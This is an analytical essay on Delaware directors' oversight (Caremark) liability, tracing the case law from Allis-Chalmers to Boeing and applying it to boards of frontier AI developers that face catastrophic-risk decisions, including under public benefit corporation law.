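# Business Risk, Legal Compliance and Directors' Oversight Liability for Frontier AI Safety

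## What must stockholders prove in an oversight claim?

Directors owe their corporation a duty to monitor what it does. The leading US case law on this duty comes from Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated. Lawyers call a claim that directors breached this duty an oversight claim, or a *Caremark* claim after a 1996 Delaware decision. Stockholders who bring one must prove bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew what their job required and did not do it. The best-known cases involve kickbacks, money laundering and food safety. Frontier AI developers raise a newer problem, because some of what could go wrong with their products may not break any law.

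A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It takes enormous computing power to train and can draft letters, write software and reason about chemistry. Catastrophic risk is the risk that such a model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

Suppose a Delaware company builds a frontier model, and its own testers report that the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The board lets the release go ahead. Months later, someone uses the model to do this, thousands of people die, and the resulting fines and lawsuits ruin the company. The victims may have claims against the company under other bodies of law. The stockholders, whose shares are now worthless, want the directors to pay for their losses.

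Because the company suffered the loss, the claim belongs to the company. Stockholders can bring it only through a derivative suit, on the corporation's behalf, and any recovery goes to the corporation. A board normally decides whether its company sues anyone, but here it would be deciding whether to sue its own members. Under Rule 23.1 of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, the stockholders must either ask the board to sue or plead particular facts showing that the directors could not consider the request impartially. They usually do the latter by showing that the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Courts therefore assess the strength of the case at the very start, on the complaint alone. Shapira (2025) recounts in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that judges routinely dismissed these complaints for decades, but that in recent years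 they have looked harder at what boards did and more readily let stockholders inspect internal documents before suing.

### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Delaware directors owe their company duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide, and they breach it only through gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. The standard example of a breach is self-dealing, such as a director selling the company his own land at twice its value.

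A Delaware judge will not rule on whether the release in the example was a terrible decision, though the stockholders would probably like to argue that it was. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest, and the decision stands unless the stockholders rebut that presumption. Chancellor Allen (1996) wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that a judge may think a decision "stupid" or even "egregious" and still have no ground for holding the directors liable, provided they used a rational process or made a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests.

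Allen's reason was that investors who hold shares in many companies can absorb the failure of one, and they want each company to take risks worth taking. Directors who had to pay personally for every imprudent bet would choose safer projects than their stockholders want. This is a good argument about losses confined to stockholders. Allen was not writing about losses like those from a pandemic, where the argument is less obviously good because a pandemic harms people who never bought a share and investors cannot diversify away from it.

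Even grossly careless directors usually don't have to pay damages. Under section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute, a company's charter may exempt directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies have adopted this exemption. It cannot cover disloyalty or acts "not in good faith", so stockholders who sue these directors for damages must prove something worse than carelessness.

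### From Allis-Chalmers to Caremark

Allen distinguished losses that follow from a board's decision from those that follow from "unconsidered inaction". If the directors in the example discussed the testers' report and voted to release, they made a decision that the business judgment rule could protect. If nobody told them about the report, they made no such decision, and the stockholders would have to argue that the directors should have arranged to hear about it.

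The Delaware Supreme Court first took up that argument in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963). Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment and had more than 31,000 employees in 24 plants and 145 sales offices. From 1956, some employees conspired with competitors to fix prices and rig bids, and the company and four employees pleaded guilty to eight indictments. Department managers set most of the prices, while the board met nearly every month and dealt with budgets and general policy. The stockholders found no evidence that any director knew of the conspiracy, so they pointed to two 1937 consent decrees that had barred the company from fixing prices on similar equipment. But only three directors had learned of the decrees, and those three had satisfied themselves that the company had not done what the decrees forbade.

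The directors won. The judges held that they could trust their subordinates until something gave them cause for suspicion, and that until then they had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage". In a part of the same sentence that lawyers quote less often, the judges also wrote that liability "might well follow" if directors ignored grounds for suspicion.

Thirty-three years later, Allen had to decide how much of this still applied. Caremark provided drug therapies and other care to patients, many of them on the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Federal law forbade it to pay anyone for referring those patients, but it gave consulting contracts and research grants to some of the doctors who prescribed its products. According to one indictment, payments to a single Minneapolis physician came to over $1.1 million. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid out about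 $250 million in all, and stockholders sued to recover the money from the directors.

On a broad reading of *Allis-Chalmers*, a board that suspected nothing did not need a system for detecting wrongdoing. Allen did not believe that the Delaware Supreme Court would still accept this. The court's recent takeover cases had treated the board's role as serious, and a board cannot supervise a company without timely information. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 had also made penalties for convicted companies much heavier but allowed reductions for those with compliance programmes, an incentive that a director acting in good faith could hardly ignore. Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to assure themselves that an adequate information and reporting system exists, but he left its level of detail to their business judgment. Liability would require "a sustained or systematic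 failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reasonable system. He thought this was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

*Caremark* is an odd foundation for a doctrine because nobody was held liable and its account of the duty rested on one trial judge's prediction of what a higher court would say. The case came to Allen as a settlement that both sides wanted him to approve, and he remarked that such hearings lack a truly adversarial process. He thought the claims "extremely weak". Experts had advised the board that the contracts were lawful, though contestable, and the company had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual and a hotline for reporting illegal conduct. Allen approved the settlement, under which the directors paid nothing.

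Allen wanted the reporting system to cover both "the corporation's compliance with law and its business performance", but when he discussed liability, he mentioned only losses "caused by non-compliance with applicable legal standards". This gap matters for AI because a model can be dangerous but lawful. The reporting system he described would cover that danger, but his description of liability does not include the resulting losses.

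### What counts as bad faith

Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care, where the charter exemption would have made most claims worthless. *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* (2006) provided a way around this problem. Stockholders had sued over a severance payment of about $130 million to Michael Ovitz, who had been Disney's president for roughly a year. They lost, but the Delaware Supreme Court used the case to explain what bad faith is.

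An actual intent to harm the company is bad faith, and nobody disputed that. Gross negligence alone is not. The judges were firm about this, because if carelessness automatically amounted to bad faith, the charter exemption that the legislature had authorised would protect no one. Between the two they recognised a further category, the conscious disregard of one's responsibilities, and they adopted the trial judge's three examples of a failure to act in good faith:

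- The director intentionally acts for some purpose other than the company's best interests.
- The director acts "with the intent to violate applicable positive law".
- The director intentionally fails to act in the face of a known duty to act.

They added that other forms of bad faith might arise. Positive law is binding law set by statute, regulation or order, such as a speed limit. Advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front is not positive law because it is only good practice.

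Oversight claims grew out of the intentional failure to act, but the intent to violate positive law matters equally here because it does not depend on any failure of monitoring. Directors can receive excellent reports, debate them carefully, sincerely believe that breaking the law will make the company richer, and still act in bad faith. If they knowingly skipped safety tests that a statute required before a model's release, stockholders could argue from the violation itself, but that argument would be unavailable if no statute required the tests, however reckless the omission looked.

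### Stone v. Ritter and the two kinds of claim

Later the same year, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter*, with Justice Holland (2006) writing for the full court. The suit was against the directors of AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches. Two fraudsters had persuaded a Tennessee branch to hold accounts for the victims of a Ponzi scheme. At least one employee suspected something illegal. Federal law required the bank to report suspicious activity, but it failed to do so in time. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties.

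Stockholders can establish the conditions for oversight liability in either of two ways. In a reporting-system claim, they must show that the directors "utterly failed" to implement any reporting system or controls. In a red-flag claim, they must show that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it. The second claim gets its name because the evidence is usually warnings that the board received and ignored. Both claims require proof that the directors "knew that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations".

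Under a reporting-system claim, stockholders must prove that the directors knew they were not doing their job as overseers. They need not prove that anyone on the board foresaw the disaster, or even knew of the particular violation that led to it. Directors who know that a product is dangerous and honestly try to deal with the danger do not have the required state of mind merely because they fail.

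Holland also moved oversight under the duty of loyalty, holding that directors who consciously disregard their responsibilities breach that duty even if they have no money at stake. The charter exemption therefore does not cover a successful oversight claim, but the test for proving one is very demanding.

The AmSouth stockholders could not meet this standard. They conceded that the board had seen no red flags, so they had to show that the bank had no real oversight system. A bureau of the US Treasury had found that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight", but the stockholders' own complaint incorporated a KPMG consultant's report describing a compliance department of nineteen people, annual presentations to the board and quarterly review by a board committee. The system had failed, but it existed and the directors had used it. In Holland's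 view, the stockholders were trying to equate "a bad outcome with bad faith".

In the AI example, much depends on who received the testers' report. If the directors received it and put it aside unread, the stockholders may have a red-flag claim. If the board never arranged to hear about safety testing, the stockholders may have a reporting-system claim, provided that the duty covers safety. If a safety committee met every quarter but a manager two levels down didn't pass the report on, the case begins to resemble AmSouth's.

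Directors rarely record a decision to neglect their duties, so judges have to infer bad faith. Shapira describes the outward signs they use. For a reporting-system claim, they ask how central the risk was to the company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court found that bad faith could be inferred because the board of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell had allegedly set up no system to monitor food safety. For a red-flag claim, judges ask how clear the warnings were and how closely they matched the harm that followed. Even if stockholders prove bad faith, the court must still determine how much the failure cost the company. Allen observed that no reporting system prevents every loss, and Shapira says it is unsettled which test of causation applies and how to calculate damages.

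Stockholders can also bring oversight claims against corporate officers. The Court of Chancery applied the duty to them in its 2023 *McDonald's* decision, as Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics notes in *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. Most officers are responsible only for overseeing their own area and, like directors, are liable only for bad faith, according to a summary by the Compliance Podcast Network. A chief executive's area is the whole company, so a founder who runs an AI developer could face a claim as an officer in addition to any claim as a director.

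### Business risk and compliance risk

This leaves open which risks directors must monitor. Business risk is the chance that a lawful decision turns out badly for the company, as when a café opens a second branch on a street with little foot traffic. Compliance risk is the chance that the company breaks a legal obligation, as when the café stores chicken at a temperature the health code forbids. Either mistake can close the café, but Delaware judges treat them very differently. In *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, Chandler (2009) dismissed oversight claims over the bank's enormous losses on subprime mortgages, which he regarded as business risk. Shapira still lists it as an open question whether the duty extends to business risks or only to clear illegalities.

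The release of a frontier model does not fit neatly under either business risk or legal compliance. Choosing when to launch a product is an ordinary business decision for a board, and the possibility of catastrophe does not by itself make it a question of legal compliance. A statute might make it one, and the obvious candidate is SB 53, California's law on frontier models.

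## Why did the Citigroup court refuse liability for business risk?

Citigroup wrote off tens of billions of dollars when the US housing market collapsed, and its stockholders argued that the directors should have seen the collapse coming. No Delaware court had yet directly decided whether the duty of oversight covers business risk. The answer matters to an AI developer's board because a model that is dangerous but lawful raises a similar legal question to Citigroup's risky mortgage portfolio, which was also lawful.

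### The losses and the warnings

Citigroup pooled securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to home buyers with weak credit records, and sold investors rights to the income. Some buyers also received an option to sell their investment back to the bank at its original value, so the bank still bore the risk of a crash. The stockholders put its total subprime exposure at $55 billion. In November 2007 the bank estimated that it would write these holdings down by another $8 billion to $11 billion. In January 2008 it announced an additional write-down of $18.1 billion and a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion.

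The stockholders' 86-page complaint alleged many red flags. In May 2005 the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the *New York Times* that he saw signs of a housing bubble nearing its end. A year later the lender Ameriquest announced it was closing all 229 of its retail offices. Another lender, ResMae, filed for bankruptcy in February 2007, and that July two rating agencies downgraded bonds backed by subprime mortgages. Chandler, who heard the case, remarked that these were little more than public reports of a worsening market. They suggested that the bank's investments might lose money, but not that anyone at the bank was doing anything wrong.

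The bank also had a system for monitoring its risks, as the stockholders admitted. A board committee on audit and risk management was responsible for discussing major credit, market and liquidity exposures with management, and it met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. The stockholders therefore argued that the system was inadequate or that the directors had not used it in good faith, but they didn't explain what was wrong with it or how the directors knew of any flaws.

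The stockholders gave two reasons for holding these directors to a higher standard. First, they argued that the board should have been more alert because Citigroup had earlier paid about $120 million over transactions that helped the energy company Enron hide its true finances. Chandler saw no connection between that scandal and the mortgage losses. Second, they stressed that many of the directors were financial experts. Chandler replied that expertise does not raise the standard for liability, although what a director knows and understands is relevant to whether he acted in bad faith. By the same reasoning, a machine-learning researcher on an AI developer's board would owe no stricter duty than the other directors, but she would find it harder to claim that she had misunderstood a safety report.

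### Why a huge loss did not show bad faith

Chandler described risk as the chance that an investment's return differs from what the investor expected, and noted that investors who accept more risk can earn more. A bank makes its money by deciding which risks are worth taking, so a judge who punished directors for taking "excessive" risk would be reviewing the central decision of their business.

He then considered what a judge can learn from a loss. Suppose a bank makes an investment with a 1% chance of disaster, and the disaster happens. The directors may have estimated the odds correctly and been unlucky, or they may have estimated them badly. The loss is the same size in both cases, so the judge can't use it to determine which happened.

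Warnings are hard to judge in hindsight, because people who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. Almost any failed deal will have had some signs against it. The stockholders were really complaining about a bad forecast. In a footnote, Chandler asked why, if directors are liable for failing to predict a crash, they shouldn't also be liable for failing to bet on it and make a fortune, and whether the warnings would then be "red (or green?) flags".

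Chandler's last reason was that the stockholders had not identified any wrongdoing inside Citigroup. Two weeks earlier, the same court had allowed claims to proceed against executives of the insurer AIG, where the complaint described financial fraud so widespread that it supported an image of a "criminal organization". The AIG stockholders had an easier pleading standard to meet, so the comparison is imperfect. But for Chandler the main difference was what the defendants had allegedly failed to stop. He wrote that directors must set up reporting systems that would alert them to fraud and crime, and that a duty to monitor business risk would be "fundamentally different".

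The court concluded that the stockholders had brought a duty-of-care claim and called it an oversight claim. Citigroup's charter contained the usual clause exempting directors from liability for carelessness, so the outcome depended on how the claim was classified.

Chandler did not distinguish between ordinary and extraordinary business risks, although the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit*, might suggest that he did, since it describes the case as one about monitoring "ordinary business risks". He wrote that business losses, "even catastrophic losses", are not evidence of misconduct without something more. But he had in mind catastrophes for the company, and the case did not require him to consider a product that might kill people.

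One claim survived. When the chief executive, Charles Prince, retired in November 2007, the board approved a package that the stockholders valued at $68 million, plus an office, an assistant and a car with a driver for up to five years. The stockholders called this waste, which means an exchange so one-sided that no business person of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company had received adequate value. Prince had made promises in return, including not to compete with the bank, but Chandler could not tell from the complaint what they were worth, so he let the claim continue. His reasoning explains why this claim survived when those about the bank's $55 billion of subprime exposure did not. A judge can compare a payment with what the company got for it much more easily than he can work out how risky a bank should have been in 2006.

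### What might still count

Chandler left open the possibility of liability for business risk, writing that a plaintiff might succeed "under some set of facts", but he did not say which facts. He suggests one possibility elsewhere, where he accepted that a director acts in bad faith by consciously disregarding an obligation to stay reasonably informed about the business and its risks. A board that deliberately avoided learning about a risk would fit this description even if the risk were lawful.

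Two Delaware lawyers, Gentile and Christensen (2009), in *In re Citigroup*, described the decision as both the birth announcement and the obituary of a duty to oversee business performance. They thought that Chandler had recognised the duty and then made it almost impossible to enforce. Their firm had represented Citigroup, so they were not neutral, but they raised a good question about what would happen if a board had a careful system for some risks and had never thought about the one that ruined the company. The monitoring systems at AmSouth and Citigroup, by contrast, had covered the type of danger that eventually materialised. If the overlooked risk was obvious enough, they suggested, bad faith might be the only explanation for missing it, though they expected to find such cases in "comic strips" rather than in real businesses.

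The example seems less far-fetched for an AI developer. Its board might review revenue, chip supplies and copyright suits every quarter but never discuss whether the company's models could help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies warn about this risk in public, so the directors could hardly say that nobody had thought of it. Under *Citigroup*, stockholders would still have to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting their job, but they would have a much better case than Citigroup's stockholders did.

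Warnings that build up slowly are harder to treat as red flags. Gentile and Christensen proposed that a red flag is information that gives the board an immediately known duty to act, and they doubted that a gradual accumulation of bad news would qualify. If each version of a model gives slightly more help with dangerous biology than the last, there may be no single test result that clearly required the board to step in. In the earlier example, by contrast, the board learns from the testers' report that an amateur can now make a pathogen.

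### How Goldman Sachs applied the rule

The Court of Chancery returned to these questions in a suit over pay and risk at Goldman Sachs. The bank had paid its employees 44% of net revenue in 2007, 48% in 2008 and 36% in 2009. Stockholders argued that this encouraged traders to gamble, because they shared in the gains while stockholders bore most of the losses. The stockholders claimed that the directors should have guarded against the reckless and unethical trading that followed. In *In re The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. Shareholder Litigation*, Glasscock (2011) examined legal compliance and business risk separately and dismissed the suit.

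Most of the conduct in the complaint was legal. Goldman had packaged and sold high-risk mortgages, and it had bet against the mortgage market while selling mortgage investments to clients. Glasscock held that lawful actions within management's discretion, even risky ones, are not red flags for unlawful conduct. He also treated damage to the bank's reputation as a risk that comes with any business decision.

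The exception was an investment called Abacus. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager, had helped choose the mortgages behind it and then bet that it would fail. Goldman sold it to other clients without telling them about his role, and according to the complaint they lost $1 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged Goldman with fraud, and Goldman settled by paying a $535 million penalty and giving up its $15 million profit. Glasscock still found no basis for inferring that the directors had wilfully ignored warnings, because the stockholders had shown only one transaction of this kind.

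On business risk, he said that the Court of Chancery had never definitively decided whether the duty of oversight applies, a more cautious reading of *Citigroup* than Gentile and Christensen's. He didn't need to settle the question himself. Goldman's audit committee had the task of helping the board oversee financial and operational risks, and the stockholders hurt their own case by alleging that the directors were "fully aware" of the bank's mortgage trading, since this suggested that the reporting system had worked.

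Glasscock did describe a claim that might succeed. The stockholders would have to show that the board consciously failed to set up any system for monitoring risk, or consciously disregarded signs that employees were taking "facially improper" risks. Risks that were "ill-advised or even bone-headed" in hindsight would not be enough. He gave no example of a lawful risk that is improper on its face, but he was clear that no court could use such a duty to decide how much risk a company should take.

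In *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority, et al. v. Blankefein, et al* (2012), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in a short order. It said that settled law controlled the legal issues and that Glasscock had applied it properly, but it did not discuss business risk. The question therefore stayed open and came up again after a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds.

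### A launch that is good for stockholders and bad for everyone else

Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model. The board believes the launch has a 98% chance of adding $20 billion to the company's value and a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, for example through a pandemic. If it causes that harm, the victims' claims bankrupt the company, and the stockholders lose the $100 billion their shares are worth but no more. The $1 trillion includes whatever the company pays its victims.

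| Outcome | Probability | Stockholders | Stockholders and outsiders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful launch | 98% | +$20 billion | +$20 billion |
| Catastrophe | 2% | −$100 billion | −$1,000 billion |
| Expected result | | +$17.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |

The stockholders' expected gain is 0.98 × $20 billion minus 0.02 × $100 billion, or $17.6 billion. When outsiders are included, the last term becomes 0.02 × $1,000 billion, which gives an expected loss of $0.4 billion. That small loss would become a gain if customers gained slightly more from the model than they paid for it, so the gap between the two columns is more important than the total. On these figures, the launch benefits stockholders if the chance of catastrophe is below about 16.7%, but it benefits everyone taken together only if the chance is below about 1.96%. Between those two numbers, a board that cares only about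 its stockholders will want to launch against outsiders' wishes. If the harm were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the stockholders' expected gain would still be $17.6 billion.

*Citigroup* protects the directors if they approve this launch, as long as it is lawful and they have informed themselves and have no conflict of interest. The launch is a bet with a large expected gain for the company. If the catastrophe occurs, the stockholders will call the launch reckless, and the directors will answer that a 2% risk sometimes comes true. The judge would not ask whether 2% was too high. Glasscock's category of facially improper risks would not obviously help the stockholders either, because he was discussing boards that fail to monitor their employees, and this board considered the risk and accepted it.

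The protection depends on the directors having considered the question. If they told the testers not to send them an estimate, to keep it out of the minutes, they would be much closer to conscious disregard. If they forgot to ask, they might have been grossly careless, but the charter exemption would normally spare them from paying damages.

Some of Chandler's reasons, such as the argument from risk and return, are much weaker when outsiders bear the loss. The same is true of Allen's argument about diversified investors. In the example, the catastrophe accounts for $20 billion of expected harm, of which stockholders bear $2 billion and outsiders $18 billion. It is hard to see why the law should encourage the board to take this risk merely because investors want it to.

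The argument about warning signs also has less force for AI developers. Citigroup's directors had to predict a national housing market they could not control. An AI developer creates the risk itself, can test the model before release and can delay the launch. A complaint that its directors ignored what the company had learned about its own product is therefore about more than a bad forecast.

Other parts of the court's reasoning still apply. After a pandemic, a judge would find it extremely difficult to decide whether 2% had been a reasonable estimate, and hindsight would probably distort her view even more than after a financial loss. The size of the harm also doesn't show that anyone broke the law, so the stockholders still couldn't point to any wrongdoing.

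The outsiders' losses are also difficult to use as a reason to expand oversight liability because a derivative suit can recover only the company's own loss, which does not include the $900 billion that the victims never receive from it. A defender of *Citigroup* could say that other laws should protect the public and that corporate law should settle disputes between investors and managers. Gentile and Christensen took roughly this view when they wrote that corporate law can do little directly to make companies run their businesses better. This argument is strong if the other laws work, but it is weaker in the example, where the company has nowhere near enough money to pay the compensation the victims are entitled to.

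### Does public benefit status change the answer?

Some AI developers have a corporate form that seems designed for this problem. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one benefit to people other than its stockholders. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI moved its for-profit business into one in October 2025. Google and Meta develop their models inside conventional corporations. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, by the law firm Weil, lists artificial intelligence among the industries where the form is now prevalent.

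The law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other groups only as far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* instead requires directors of public benefit corporations to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The people affected would include the potential victims of a pandemic. A board with this duty could give up the $17.6 billion because of the danger to outsiders, without arguing that caution would make the stockholders richer.

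But the duty creates little risk of liability for directors who go ahead. Under section 365(b), directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard resembles the test for waste that the stockholders used against Prince's retirement package. Another law firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, calls section 365(b) a statutory business judgment rule in *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026). Directors who studied the $1 trillion risk and decided that the model's benefits justified it would probably meet the standard, at least when the expected costs and benefits are as close as they are in the table. They would have more trouble meeting it with a $10 trillion harm, which turns the expected total into a loss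 of about $180 billion.

The Court of Chancery applied section 365(b) in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was running short of cash. A committee of independent directors approved a rescue that allowed two lenders to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. The conversion could raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders complained that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

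When directors sell control of a conventional company, they must normally seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Cook held that this rule cannot apply to directors who must also balance other interests, and he dismissed the claim. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had criticised only its search for a better financial offer. They did not allege that it had failed to inform itself about students or the company's mission. Cooley notes that MPower's directors won because of this gap in the complaint, not because the record showed they had balanced the interests well. The decision therefore gives little guidance on how much attention a board must pay to outsiders. Richards, Layton & Finger add that Cook suggested he would have dismissed the claims even against a conventional corporation, under a separate statutory protection.

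An AI developer's board that studied its revenue forecasts and ignored all evidence about public safety would have a weaker claim to be "informed" than MPower's committee did. The stockholders would still probably not recover damages, because under section 365(c) a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for purposes of the charter exemption unless the director has a conflict of interest. Owning the company's shares does not create a conflict by itself, so a founder with a large stake would not automatically lose this protection.

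The outsiders cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under Section 365(b), directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit or the outsiders' own interests. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. In a private company worth $100 billion, that is a stake of roughly $2 billion. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, a stake of $2 million is enough.

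Section 365(c) lets a company adopt a stricter rule in its charter, under which a failure to balance counts as bad faith or disloyalty. The section excuses only failures to balance. It does not affect ordinary oversight claims, such as a claim that a director consciously ignored a legal duty to test a model.

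## Why did the Blue Bell and first Boeing claims survive when the second Boeing claim failed?

Citigroup's board at least had a system for monitoring the bank's risks. In 2019 a stockholder of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell argued that its board had none for food safety, and the Delaware Supreme Court let his claim proceed. Boeing's stockholders won a similar ruling in 2021 after two of the company's aircraft crashed, but in August 2026 the same judge dismissed a new claim over an accident on another Boeing plane. Safety was central to both companies' businesses, and regulators supervised it at both. The rulings differed because of how hard the directors had tried to monitor safety.

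### Blue Bell's board had no system for food safety

Blue Bell Creameries, a private company, is one of the largest ice-cream makers in the United States. In early 2015 some of its ice cream carried listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal food poisoning, and three people died. The company recalled all of its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* recounts. The recall nearly bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019).

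Jack Marchand, a stockholder, inspected Blue Bell's records and then brought a derivative suit. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the board's minutes for that year never mentioned them, according to VanHofwegen's case brief, *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. According to a summary on JD Supra, Marchand had not alleged that Blue Bell lacked the monitoring systems required by food regulations, and managers had regularly reported to the board on the company's operations. The court took his claim to be that a reporting system had worked badly, and the AmSouth stockholders had already lost with that claim.

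The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) looked for a board-level system for monitoring food safety and, on the facts in the complaint, found none. No committee dealt with food safety, no rule required managers to tell the board about food-safety risks, and the directors had no schedule for discussing them. The minutes showed no regular discussion of the subject. Managers had given the board some good news about food safety but not the reports that contradicted it.

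Strine's test was whether the directors had made some effort of their own to put a monitoring system in place, which they could design as they saw fit. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) calls the Blue Bell facts unusual and egregious, because the complaint supported an inference that the board "made no effort" to monitor the safety of the company's only product.

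Blue Bell's compliance with some food regulations did not defeat the claim against its directors. Most such rules bind the company and its staff and require nothing of the board. A plant can keep every required record without any director learning that a test has found listeria.

The regular reports on operations didn't help either, because managers decided what went into them. Managers who are embarrassed by a problem, or think they can fix it quietly, have a reason to leave it out. Blue Bell's managers knew about the listeria, but Strine wrote that "this information never made its way to the board" (quoted in Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation*, 2019).

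He treated the managers' silence as further evidence that the board had no reporting system. In the earlier AI example, a manager's failure to pass on the testers' report would therefore support the stockholders' claim if the board had never asked anyone for test results.

Strine still needed a basis for inferring bad faith, since a board can also neglect something through carelessness. He relied on the importance of what the directors had neglected. The directors of a company that sells only ice cream know that the ice cream must be safe, so if they make no effort to monitor its safety, a judge can reasonably suspect that they knew they weren't doing their job. The directors could have answered, like those of Allis-Chalmers, that they trusted their managers and had no cause for suspicion. After *Marchand*, that answer is not enough to end a case at the start when the risk is central to the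 business.

### What "mission critical" means

Judges call such a risk mission critical, meaning a compliance or safety matter so central to the business that the board itself must try to monitor it. Blue Bell was an easy case. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* explains that a company with one product could thrive only if customers were confident that the product was safe to eat.

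In October 2019 the Court of Chancery applied the idea to a board that had received reports. Stockholders of Clovis Oncology, which was developing a lung-cancer drug, alleged that the directors had ignored reports that the drug was unlikely to pass regulatory tests, and that the company lost $1 billion in value when the market found out (Reynolds, 2019, *Directors May Face Oversight Liability*). Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court of Chancery Highlights the Significance of Director Oversight* adds that the directors had allegedly failed to monitor the trial's protocols and the company's compliance with regulations, and had let the company mislead investors about the drug's chances of approval.

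The Delaware Supreme Court had just reversed Vice Chancellor Slights's dismissal of Marchand's suit when he let the Clovis claim proceed. *In re Clovis* (Zeberkiewicz and Greco, 2020) quotes his view that oversight "must be more rigorously exercised" where outside regulation governs a company's mission-critical operations. Slights distinguished managing a risk inherent in a business plan from complying with positive law. Whether a cancer drug will work is a business risk, and a board may stake the company's future on it, but the board must follow the regulator's rules for testing the drug. Directors therefore know what they have to check, and a judge can determine whether they checked it without having to second-guess their strategy.

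The stockholders still had to plead bad faith, so "more rigorously" does not mean that ordinary negligence is enough for liability. Slights wrote that the duty "does not demand omniscience". He held that red flags must be visible to a careful observer, whom he defined as someone watching the company's mission-critical regulatory issues. The extra rigour concerns which issues directors must watch, and they are liable only if they ignore those issues in bad faith.

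Blue Bell and Clovis both worked under detailed regulation, so neither case decided whether a danger would count if no law governed it.

### What Boeing's board lacked before the first crash

The Boeing 737 MAX was an older aircraft with new, larger engines that tended to tilt its nose up. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, which relied on a single sensor of a type known to be unreliable. On October 29, 2018, MCAS repeatedly forced down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died. The fleet was grounded for twenty months. Boeing estimated its costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion for litigation.

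Stockholders sued the directors, and Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, ruled that the stockholders had adequately pleaded both kinds of oversight claim. The reporting-system claim covered the years before the first crash. From 2011 until August 2019, none of the board's five standing committees had aircraft safety in its charter. When the audit committee dealt with risk, it was mostly financial risk, and the committee never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between the start of development and the grounding. When the full board approved the aircraft in August 2011, the directors asked about engine options, the schedule and customer contracts. According to three attendees, nobody asked how larger engines would affect safety. John Briggs, a former director, said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

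Mid-level managers ran Boeing's internal process for safety complaints, the Safety Review Board, and it had no reporting line to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX warned the head of the programme that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane, but no director heard about the warning.

Boeing's lawyers argued that the board had regularly discussed safety and tracked the plane's certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Zurn gave these points little weight. Some of the discussions concerned the safety of factory workers, and some of the evidence consisted of slides that called safety an "enduring value". The directors had tracked the certification because they cared about production schedules and revenue. As in *Marchand*, satisfying the regulator did not mean the board had a system of its own.

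Zurn stressed that the failings in *Marchand* are not a checklist, and that she went through them only because the facts at Boeing were so similar. A board without a safety committee could monitor safety in some other way. Zurn also treated the safety of Boeing's commercial aircraft as mission critical even though the company had other lines of business. Commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017. This leaves some doubt about whether the safety of frontier models would be mission critical at a company such as Google, for which they are one business among many.

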